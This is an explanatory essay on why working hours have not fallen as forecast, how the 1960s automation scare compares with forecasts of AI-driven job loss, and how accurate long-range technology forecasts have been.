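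**Unions and laws.** Europeans decide working hours jointly to a much greater degree than Americans do. National agreements and statutes set working weeks and give most employees at least four weeks of paid holiday, while American federal law guarantees none. The sociologist Aaron Benanav, quoted in the *Washington Post* article, says that most past cuts in hours came through collective bargaining. The US Senate approved a 30-hour week in 1933, but industry opposed the bill and it died in the House.

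Europeans also pay more tax on an extra hour's earnings, and those taxes fund health care and pensions that they receive whether or not they work that hour. This weakens the substitution effect but leaves the income effect in place. Economists still dispute how much of the gap in working hours comes from taxes and how much from unions and law, partly because countries with strong unions also tend to have high taxes.

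**Work as a source of meaning.** Many people like their jobs or would feel lost without them. This probably partly explains why professionals work long hours, as they already had longer weeks than manual workers when Kreps testified. But most people who can afford to retire do so, and few return. The large gain in free time came at the end of life, which would not have happened if work were mainly a pleasure.

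The test favors institutions (unions, laws, taxes and the way employers pay for benefits) as the explanation for the gap of about 400 hours. But even Germans work some 500 hours a year more than Keynes forecast, and the best available explanations for that remainder are still new wants and the rising pay people give up for each hour off.

### Promises of a shorter week from AI

Business leaders have revived the forecast. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said in 2023 that the next generation would probably work three and a half days a week. Bill Gates suggested in 2025 that two or three might be enough. Politicians have turned the idea into a demand. In March 2024 senators debated a 32-hour week at a hearing titled *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, 2024). The hearing also revisited the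 union leader Walter Reuther's old hope that automation would make a four-day week possible.

The formula shows how much richer people would have to be. If workers go on responding as they have in the long run, with an *e* of 0.2, the week shrinks only when pay rises enormously:

| Week | Hours | Rise in pay needed | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four days | 32 | 3-fold | 56 | 12 |
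| Three days | 24 | 13-fold | 129 | 27 |
| Two days | 16 | 98-fold | 231 | 48 |

Growth of ten percent a year would be far faster than any rich country has sustained, though some people expect AI to bring it. Growth that fast would make Dimon's forecast plausible within a generation. At ordinary growth rates, the forecast would come true only if people wanted leisure much more than they have so far, or if a law shortened working hours.

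These sums take for granted that the gains reach people as pay, and with AI they may not. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), an economic model from November, makes the difference easy to see. In its main version, hours change as

0.5 × (percentage rise in hourly pay) − 0.3 × (percentage rise in consumption).

In the model, if AI raises pay and consumption by 1 percent each, hours rise by 0.2 percent, whereas historically hours fell as pay rose. In the variant with a stronger income effect, the effects of higher pay and higher consumption cancel, so hours don't change. The model was built for the first years of a transition and need not match two centuries of data, but that makes it unsuitable for forecasting whether leisure will grow in the long run.

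If hourly pay instead stayed flat while households grew richer from dividends or government payments, an hour off would cost no more in lost pay than before, and only the income effect would remain. By the same equation, an eightfold rise in consumption would then cut a 40-hour week to about 21 hours, without any change in people's preferences. So AI could shorten the working week where rising wages did not, provided that ordinary households receive the income. If the income goes to a small number of shareholders, they can stop working, but everyone else's hours stay the same.

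An eightfold rise is far outside the range of the evidence, which comes partly from lotteries. Swedish lottery winners made a lasting cut in their earnings of only about 10 kronor for every 100 of extra income, according to the model's documentation. People spend most of a windfall on consumption even when it doesn't change their hourly wage.

### What happens to the minutes saved

Workers already save some time with AI. If they save 1.4 percent of all working time, as in the earlier illustration, that is 34 minutes in a 40-hour week. Most workers cannot go home 34 minutes early, because their contracts fix their hours and they save only a few minutes at a time, which they fill with the next task.

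The best measurement so far comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of some 25,000 workers in 2023 and 2024 to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3 percent of their time, a little over an hour in a 37-hour week, and most put it into other work. Their recorded hours did not change, and the records were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 1 percent. The study covered the chatbots of two or three years ago. Agents that finish a day's work unaided could free time in larger blocks, which would be easier to take as a day off.

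Trials of the four-day week show that some employers can make the exchange, but they are weak evidence about other employers. The firms volunteered, and of the five finished trials that Veal reviewed, researchers had published only one in a peer-reviewed journal. The best-known case, Iceland, is also the most exaggerated. Newspapers reported that 2,500 workers there had moved to a four-day week, but 61 of the 66 workplaces cut the week by between one and three hours. The national agreements that followed shortened the week by 65 minutes in the public sector and 35 minutes in the private sector. The private-sector cut almost exactly matches the 34 minutes estimated above.

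Iceland's unions got those minutes for most of the country at once, which individual workers could hardly have done. If the European gap is a guide, AI will shorten the week first where unions bargain over hours for whole industries, as in Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, and last in the United States. An even fall in hours across these countries would suggest that higher incomes, rather than union bargaining, had led people to work less. If hours fell nowhere while pay doubled, the substitution effect would still be offsetting the income effect, as it nearly did in America after 1950.

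## Counting what machines can do as jobs lost: the 1960s automation scare and AI

In the 1960s some forecasters expected automation to bring a life of leisure, while others expected mass unemployment. If an economy needs less labor for each unit of output, people can work shorter hours, or some can lose their jobs. The pessimists estimated what machines would soon be able to do and counted it as lost work. But after a machine becomes able to do a task, several further steps must happen before a job disappears, and most of them depend on prices, buyers and employers.

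### The automation scare

In March 1964 a group of 35 writers, academics and activists called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution". They wrote briefly about nuclear weapons and civil rights and at length about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They argued that such systems could produce almost without limit while using less and less labor. They concluded that wages could then no longer distribute income, so the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

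As evidence, they cited figures on productivity and unemployment. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average, yet unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent or more. They credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. They predicted that if cybernation spread through services, as many authorities expected, "no significant job creation" would take place in the private sector in the coming years.

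Other forecasts went further. Time's *The Cybernated Generation* reported that some radical forecasters expected as little as 2 percent of the workforce to have jobs. The social scientist Donald Michael, whom a critic quoted in The New York Review of Books, thought computers would disrupt the whole labor market, "from executives to menials", within ten to twenty years.

The most famous forecast about the machines themselves came from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Simon did not expect this to cause mass unemployment, though people often quote it as if he did. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) recounts how he had already used the economic principle of comparative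 advantage in 1960 to explain why machines able to do any job would not necessarily do every job. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Employers gain most by using the computers for arithmetic, so they will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

Simon was badly wrong about the machines but right about employment in his own time. In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of rapid technical progress, and concluded that economic institutions, not technology, set the level of employment. He thought "the bogeyman of automation" distracted people from real problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons.

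Senators took the fear seriously enough to hold hearings. In July 1963 Jacob Javits and eight colleagues proposed a presidential commission on automation. In their resolution, they called the readjustment of displaced workers a major national problem, particularly at the unemployment level of the time. Some 26 witnesses had testified on the subject by the session of 6 July 1964, transcribed in the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). Congress created the commission that August. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, Walter Reuther and several heads of companies.

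### What the commission found

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that the country was close to a glut of productivity that would make paid work obsolete. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work", its members wrote. They blamed the high unemployment of 1954 to 1965 on weak demand, and they showed why with a simple sum:

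output growth needed to hold unemployment steady = growth in output per hour + growth in the labor force − fall in hours per worker.

*Technology and the American Economy*, the 1966 report of the US automation commission, projected that over the next few years productivity would grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, while hours per worker would fall by 0.3 to 0.4 percent. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 percent a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by about 4.5 percent a year, helped by a tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent while productivity was still rising quickly. If machines had been causing the unemployment, more spending should not have reduced it.

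The commission also found no sharp break in technology. Outside farming, output per hour had grown by 2.5 percent a year since the war, compared with 2 percent before it. A major discovery still took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. According to an exchange in The New York Review of Books, the Labor Department had studied 36 industries and did not mention computers as likely to be useful in 16 of them.

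Many displaced workers still fared badly. Farm productivity rose 5.7 percent a year after 1947 while farm output rose only 1.4 percent, and the number of farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million in 17 years. Many who left, especially Black workers from the South, moved to cities where they could not find decent jobs. The commission recommended public jobs for people whom private employers would not hire, and a minimum income for families. It therefore agreed with much of what the Triple Revolution committee proposed, though it rejected the committee's explanation of the problem.

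The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date* gives the figures for what happened next:

| Year | People employed | Unemployment rate | Share of people 16 and over with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 69.3 million | 5.2% | 55.7% |
| 1969 | 77.9 million | 3.5% | 58.0% |
| 1975 | 85.8 million | 8.5% | 56.1% |
| 1982 | 99.5 million | 9.7% | 57.8% |
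| 2000 | 136.9 million | 4.0% | 64.4% |
| 2016 | 151.4 million | 4.9% | 59.7% |

Private employers added more than nine million jobs in the five years after the memorandum. The Vietnam War accounts for some of that growth, so the 1970s and early 1980s are a better test of the automation theory than the late 1960s alone. In those later years, unemployment rose far above its 1964 level while productivity grew unusually slowly, which is the opposite of what the theory implies.

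The commission's own projection was a little too optimistic. The estimate it requested assumed 3 percent unemployment in 1975 and projected a gain of 18.3 million jobs by that year. The actual gain was about 16.5 million, with the economy in a deep recession that the assumption had ruled out.

The pessimists were right about one group, the discouraged workers who were leaving the labor force without appearing in the unemployment rate. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who are working or looking for work has fallen from about 97 percent in the mid-1960s to about 89 percent. The overall share of people with a job rose anyway because so many women took paid work. According to a history of the debate published in The American Interest, automation began to eliminate large numbers of middle-skill jobs after the recession of 1973–74, when the public had already stopped discussing it.

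### From a task to a job

Whether a job disappears after a machine learns one of its tasks depends on five further things:

1. **Cost.** The machine, including installing it and checking its output, has to cost less than the person's time. Industrial robots went to work at General Motors in 1961, but few American manufacturers bought them, because labor was plentiful and the robots were expensive.
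2. **The share of the job.** Most jobs combine many tasks. If a machine takes over a few of them, the worker spends more time on the rest.
3. **Demand.** When the product gets cheaper, customers may buy more of it.
4. **New tasks.** Someone has to supervise the machine, repair it, or do work that was previously too expensive to do at all.
5. **Speed.** If employers need fewer people, they can lay workers off or simply stop replacing those who leave.

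The fear of automation usually rests on a mistake about demand. Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* traces the fear partly to the assumption that buyers want a fixed amount of goods. Under that assumption, if an automatic machine lets a worker make twice as many widgets an hour, half the hours of work disappear.

Suppose an industry employs 100 people, and AI takes over 30 percent of the work in each unit of output at almost no cost. The industry now needs 70 people to produce what it did before. If competition passes the savings on to customers, the price falls, and sales rise by an amount that depends on the elasticity of demand (roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent):

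employment = 70 × (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity).

| Elasticity of demand | Workers, if wages are the whole cost (price falls 30%) | Workers, if wages are half the cost (price falls 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 76 |
| 1 | 100 | 82 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 89 |
| 2 | 143 | 97 |

The same technology can destroy 30 jobs or create 43, so someone who knows only that AI can do 30 percent of the work cannot tell whether employment will rise or fall. Farming was close to the top row, because people who can already afford enough food don't eat much more when it gets cheaper.

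Even in the top row, customers who spend less on this product can spend more on others, which creates jobs elsewhere. This is why the commission cared so much about total spending. But the new jobs may be in another city and require different skills, as laid-off coal miners in Appalachia found.

New tasks also raise the numbers. If using the AI requires ten more people to check its work, the top row becomes 80 instead of 70.

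Who bears the loss depends on how fast the industry shrinks. Suppose it shrinks from 100 workers to 84, and ten people retire or quit every year. If this takes eight years, employers hire 64 people instead of 80, and hardly anyone notices. If it takes two years, they hire four instead of 20. Nobody is laid off in either case, but in the second, graduates looking for a first job find four-fifths of the openings gone.

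### Frey and Osborne, and the radiologists

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of being automated, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels and on traits such as the dexterity, originality and persuasion each occupation requires, then applied it to 702 occupations. The 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations whose probability of being automatable was above 70 percent in the model.

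Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, and said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually disappear. Many journalists and politicians still read the estimate as a forecast of job losses. By 2023 about 161 million Americans had jobs, 12 percent more than in 2013, and unemployment had fallen from 7.4 to 3.6 percent. The estimate's second decade runs until 2033.

The estimate also judged whole occupations. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks that individual workers reported doing. They estimated that only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, because even people in "automatable" occupations spend much of their time on work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with customers.

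The model was a poor guide to which jobs AI would reach first. It gave accountants a 94 percent chance of automation and application software developers about 4 percent, but programming has since become one of the things AI does best.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, made a more specific forecast in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

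American radiology programs kept training radiologists despite Hinton's advice to stop. In 2025 they offered a record number of training places, about 1,200, and hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, and that they used AI routinely. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

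His correction explains most of the error. One study found that hospital radiologists spent only a little over a third of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Replacing them would also have required regulators and insurers to accept diagnoses without a doctor's signature, and most did not. Meanwhile, doctors kept ordering more scans. A medical graduate who took Hinton's advice in 2017 and avoided radiology would otherwise have finished the five-year training in 2022, during a shortage of radiologists.

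His ten years ended in late 2026. Image-reading software is far better now than when he spoke, so his forecast of what it could do may still look good. His advice was bad because it skipped every step between what the software can do and the loss of jobs.

### Forecasts since 2025

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He was warning of a possibility and wanted governments to act on it. The five-year period ends in 2030.

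Such a change would show up in productivity before then. If output keeps growing by 2.5 percent a year while employment falls by a tenth over five years, output per worker has to rise by about 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the latest 2.1 percent growth in output per hour. If unemployment were that high while productivity grew at its ordinary rate, the economy would be in a slump, as in the 1950s, and AI would be at most one cause.

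Other business leaders disagree with Amodei, including some who sell AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026) collect several business leaders' statements from this year in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had expected more displacement by now. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that run AI, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". But Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that this year's graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu checked Fink's statement, which is the easiest to check.

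### The evidence on young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with occupations in which it can do little. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the first group fell by 16 percent relative to the second, after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, and it remained when technology firms were left out.

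This is the best evidence so far that AI is costing some people jobs, and it fits the pattern that hiring cuts would produce. But 16 percent is a difference between two groups. If there would have been 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but eight would-be programmers became electricians instead, the groups would number 92 and 108. That is a relative fall of 15 percent with nobody out of work. The fall also began around the time interest rates rose steeply and many firms stopped hiring after a post-pandemic boom, and controls can remove only part of the effect of those changes.

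Fairlie and Wu measured unemployment instead, using the government's monthly household survey through August 2026. They looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when new graduates are looking for work and unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

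So Fink's fear did not come true this summer. That doesn't contradict the payroll study, since a graduate who wanted to program but now works in a shop counts as employed in the household survey and as one fewer programmer in the payroll data. The survey also reaches few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. Fairlie and Wu list four studies from 2026 that find sizeable effects and four that find little or point to other causes. The first group includes a new version of the payroll study, which Stanford's Digital Economy Lab posted in August.

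Evidence from Europe suggests that the effects have mostly been on hiring. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that French firms' permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. Fewer contracts were also ending, which leaves fewer vacancies to fill even if AI plays no part, so it is unclear how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI.

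Humlum and Vestergaard found no more change in earnings than in hours in their records from Denmark, where firms can hire and fire almost as easily as in America. They did find that chatbots had created new tasks for about 8 percent of workers in the exposed occupations, such as teachers who now check whether pupils wrote their own homework.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the opposite of the payroll result. They followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure by how much people used Anthropic's Claude for each occupation's tasks. They found no effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023. For service workers the figure was 24.3 percent, which is hard to believe after two years of a tool that few service workers use. Some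 other change in low-wage pay, after its unusually fast rise during the pandemic, may explain that figure.

Few workers report losing a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 percent had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Three percent of the workforce is roughly five million people. American employers made some 70 million layoffs and dismissals over the same period, so AI would account for about one in fourteen. However, people do not always know why they lost a job, and the survey could not count jobs that employers never advertised.

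### The falling share of income paid to employees

Employees' pay and benefits made up about 58 percent of American gross domestic income around 1970 and about 52 percent in 2022. This decline looks like what the Triple Revolution committee expected, with a growing share of output going to machines.

The timing of that decline doesn't fit AI very well, because all of it came before most people had heard of chatbots. Economists attribute it to a mixture of earlier automation, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms, but they disagree about the proportions.

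If AI has lowered the employees' share since then, the data center building boom is a more likely cause than AI replacing workers or holding down their pay. Edlich and Slok estimate that AI costs workers $28 billion a year in lost pay, which, even if right, is less than a tenth of one percent of national income. The boom has brought enormous profits to chip makers and data center owners, and gross income also includes the wear on their equipment, which loses value within a few years. If pay grows by 2 percent in a year and all other income by 4 percent, the employees' share falls by about half a point, even if no worker is worse off.

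### If machines can also do the new tasks

The 1964 forecast failed because demand grew and people moved into work that machines could not do. A computer that kept accounts, for example, could not nurse the sick. The strongest argument that AI is different is that a sufficiently general system could learn the new work as well. If a company creates a new job, such as checking AI's output, the next model may be able to do it before a person has finished training for it. Growth in demand would then create work only for machines.

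The earlier example shows how suddenly this could happen. Suppose again that the industry has 100 workers, wages are its only cost, and the elasticity is 1.5, and that AI does its part of the work at 5 percent of what a person would cost.

| Share of the work AI does | Workers employed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 30% | 116 |
| 50% | 131 |
| 90% | 181 |
| 95% | 164 |
| 98% | 110 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 100% | 0 |

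Employment grows through most of the automation process, because each step makes the product cheaper and customers buy more. Near the end, the price can hardly fall any further, and each additional task that AI takes over only reduces employment. Something like this growth happened among American weavers in the 19th century. The economist James Bessen found that machines took over 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth while the number of weavers rose. An industry in which AI does half the work and employment is growing may therefore be safe, or it may be most of the way to its employment peak. Radiology's growth doesn't show which is true of that field.

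Simon would reply with comparative advantage. As long as computing power is limited, its owners will use it where it gains them most and leave the rest to people, even if AI is better at everything. That argument is sound, but it guarantees only that some work will remain, not that the work will pay well. If AI can do an hour of a person's work for a dollar of computing, no employer will pay a person much more than a dollar for it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same point in 1950, comparing automatic machines to slave labor and saying that anyone who competes with slave labor must accept its conditions. People would keep better-paid work only where computing stayed expensive, robots stayed clumsy, or customers insisted on a human being.

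In 1964 this argument rested on a forecast that machines would advance decades sooner than they did. Recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI's progress, as they did on the FrontierMath benchmark, so the failure of the 1960s forecasts is weak reassurance about what AI will be able to do. It is better evidence about cost, demand and speed, which worked in much the same way for looms, robots and radiology software.

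Several figures would show that the new case had arrived:

- Experienced workers would start losing jobs in exposed occupations while the output of those occupations kept growing. So far the payroll data show losses only among the young.
- Firms would create new kinds of work and give it to AI from the start. The 6 percent in Dixon's survey who found new kinds of jobs would shrink even as companies spent more on AI.
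- People who lost jobs in software or customer service would take longer to find others, and the new jobs would pay less. The government asks displaced workers about this every two years.
- Output per hour would grow by 4 or 5 percent a year for several years. In 1964 the committee had three years of growth above 3.5 percent, during a recovery from recession, when productivity usually rises quickly. A longer run that began without a recession would be much stronger evidence.

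High productivity growth alone would not show that AI is reducing the need for human work. If displaced programmers were still finding new work at similar pay, AI would be eliminating particular jobs, as earlier machines did.

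## How accurate long-range forecasts were as a whole, and why their authors were so sure

Forecasts of a great famine, a fifteen-hour work week and the death of religion are famous because they failed. They show how forecasts can go wrong, but not how often they do. If experts made 1,000 forecasts in the 1960s and writers still write about only the 20 worst, readers cannot tell whether 100 of the other 980 came true or 900 did. Forecasters create the opposite bias when they promote new books by quoting their past successes.

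Working out a failure rate requires scoring every forecast on a complete list written before the outcomes were known. Results from the few people who have done this suggest that a little under half of confident long-range technical forecasts came true on time, and that forecasts of social effects did worse.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known list of long-range forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently rate each item from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 percent of the items had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

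The judges gave high ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. They gave some of their lowest ratings to forecasts of human hibernation for months at a time and nuclear explosives for mining. Albright sorted the items into nine fields, from defense to lifestyle. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, and no other field did better than about half. He attributes the difference to trends already plainly visible in 1967, when computing was getting steadily cheaper and more capable. Lower costs also let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

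Kahn and Wiener were confident in their hundred main forecasts, so 45 percent is a worse score than it would be for a list of long shots. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, checks this reading against the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. The book gives these even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If those were less likely, Kahn and Wiener must have thought each of the main hundred more than 83 percent likely.

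The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, shows how costly such confidence is. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 90 percent scores 0.01 for each hit and 0.81 for each miss. With 45 hits in 100, the average is

0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45.

Zero is perfect, and a person who answered "50 percent" to every item would have scored 0.25.

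Kahn and Wiener did say their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. They warned that even the most probable of their broad scenarios might have less than one chance in a hundred of happening. Muehlhauser thinks these warnings applied to the scenarios and not to the list of 100 items, which seems right, since the list comes with its own odds. He also points out that nobody asked other experts about the same items in 1967, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than their colleagues. But we can judge whether they were overconfident without that comparison, by checking their stated odds against what happened.

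### How the scorer changes the score

Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, went through the same 100 items and found that 49 percent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. The success rate is therefore 49 or 74 percent, depending on whether near misses count. He had expected better, because he and his colleagues had scored their own forecasts at about 67 percent.

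The gap is far wider for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were right or essentially right. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list a supporter had cited for this claim and put the figure at 7 percent.

| Forecasts | Scorer | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Albright's judges | about 45% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Hines, strictly | 49% |
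| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Hines, counting near misses | 74% |
| Hines and colleagues | themselves | about 67% |
| Kurzweil | Kurzweil | 86% |
| Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |

Vague wording makes such disagreements possible. Kahn and Wiener forecast "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which would probably be true of any 33-year period. Albright's judges disagreed most about items like this and least about plain ones such as satellite broadcasts to homes. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* names vagueness as a main obstacle to scoring old forecasts. A precise forecast can also become impossible to check, for example if a government agency stops collecting the figure. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was precise and can be checked, and it was 2 to 5 percent too high.

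To avoid choosing forecasters by their reputation for success or failure, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. None had a good record. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent, while Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt had mostly written too vaguely to score. But the list includes only famous futurists, and people may become famous futurists by saying startling things. Luu also compared them with more accurate forecasters but, as Luu admits, chose those from memory, so the comparison is weak.

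One forecaster, the economist Bryan Caplan, was right every time, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. We therefore learn little from the share of correct forecasts unless we know how hard they were to get right.

Kurzweil started from the same trend that served Kahn and Wiener so well, the rapid improvement of computers, but he wrongly took it as a model for nearly everything else, including life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that the gain would exceed a year within ten years. By Luu's figures, Americans were gaining about 0.2 years annually at the time.

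### RAND's expert panels

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, published the first well-known long-range forecast made with the Delphi method. In this method, organizers question experts separately, send each one a summary of everyone's answers, and invite them to reconsider. The answers are anonymous, so a loud or eminent colleague can't dominate the group.

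For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 took part. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For example, the median expert gave 1975 as the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance of reliable weather forecasts, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

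Some of these dates were very uncertain. The panel's median date for the use of drugs to control personality was 2050, but it moved to 2000 after the organizers reworded the question and asked again. Gordon and Helmer could only guess why, since the panels were small and their membership changed between rounds. They did not claim that the predictions were reliable.

Later reviews of the study list hits and misses but give no percentage. In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon himself names 13 forecasts that were on target, including organ transplants, automatic translation and oral contraceptives. His five big misses include fusion power, a human landing on Mars and limited control of the weather. His review, which he calls cursory, is generous. American women had been able to buy the contraceptive pill since 1960, and surgeons had transplanted a kidney in 1954, so the panel can at most have forecast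 how common these things would become. "Reliable weather forecasts" in the 1964 questionnaire appears as "more reliable weather forecasts" in his list of successes, which is much easier to achieve.

The two panels closest to social forecasting did no better. The population panel expected fewer than 6 billion people in 2000, although UN demographers had published a projection of 6.28 billion six years earlier. It expected 8 billion in 2100, but Bauman (2020) concedes in RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, that the world had almost reached that figure by 2020. The automation panel thought serious social upheaval possible and almost unanimously expected laws to regulate automation. Bauman credits the study with foreseeing that robots would eliminate some jobs, but that is a much smaller change than the upheaval the panel thought possible.

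*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reviewed another Delphi forecast, made in 1969, more strictly by asking its contributors to judge it. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had lost faith in the exercise.

### Technology and its effects

All these lists consist mainly of technical forecasts. The best evidence that social forecasts do worse comes from an older period. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions about technology with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

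One reason is that a forecast of a technology's effects also depends on the technology arriving. A forecast that home computers will empty the offices assumes that people will have home computers. If there is a 45 percent chance that the computers arrive on time, and a 60 percent chance that they would then empty the offices, the forecast has a 27 percent chance of coming true. Forecasters who think mainly about the machine tend to overlook the second probability.

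About 80 percent of the computer forecasts in *The Year 2000* were right, but the book also said that Americans would probably choose far shorter working years, and they did not. The economist John Kay notes that automated grocery stores, which Kahn and Wiener's institute also expected, were technically feasible but that shoppers didn't want them. Kay adds that someone who assumed in 1966 that the past pace of change would continue would have expected far too much progress in transport, materials and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

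Wise also found that forecasts of no change were about as accurate as forecasts of change, so assuming little would change was not a safe rule either. In his sample, specific expertise made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made a slight difference at best.

### Specialists against simple rules

A fairer test of expertise fixes the questions in advance, asks for probabilities, and compares specialists' answers with those of non-specialists and of a mechanical rule. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began running such tests in the 1980s. In his first large study, which covered events one to five years ahead, specialists struggled to beat both experts from other fields and the rule that things will change about as often as they usually do. They did better than chance, though, and Tetlock complains that reviewers exaggerated how badly they did.

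He had also asked a few people for much longer-range forecasts, and the last of these came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely borders were to change. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column gives the score for assigning every country the same probability, equal to how often such changes happened overall.

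| Question | Specialists | Other forecasters | Overall rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Changes of borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

All the forecasters beat the simple rule, so some skill survives even over decades. Specialists on nuclear weapons did clearly better than the others. When they gave a country more than an even chance of getting the bomb, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, against 45 percent for the others. Specialists on borders had no advantage, possibly because building a bomb takes years of visible preparation, while a secession can depend on one leader's fall.

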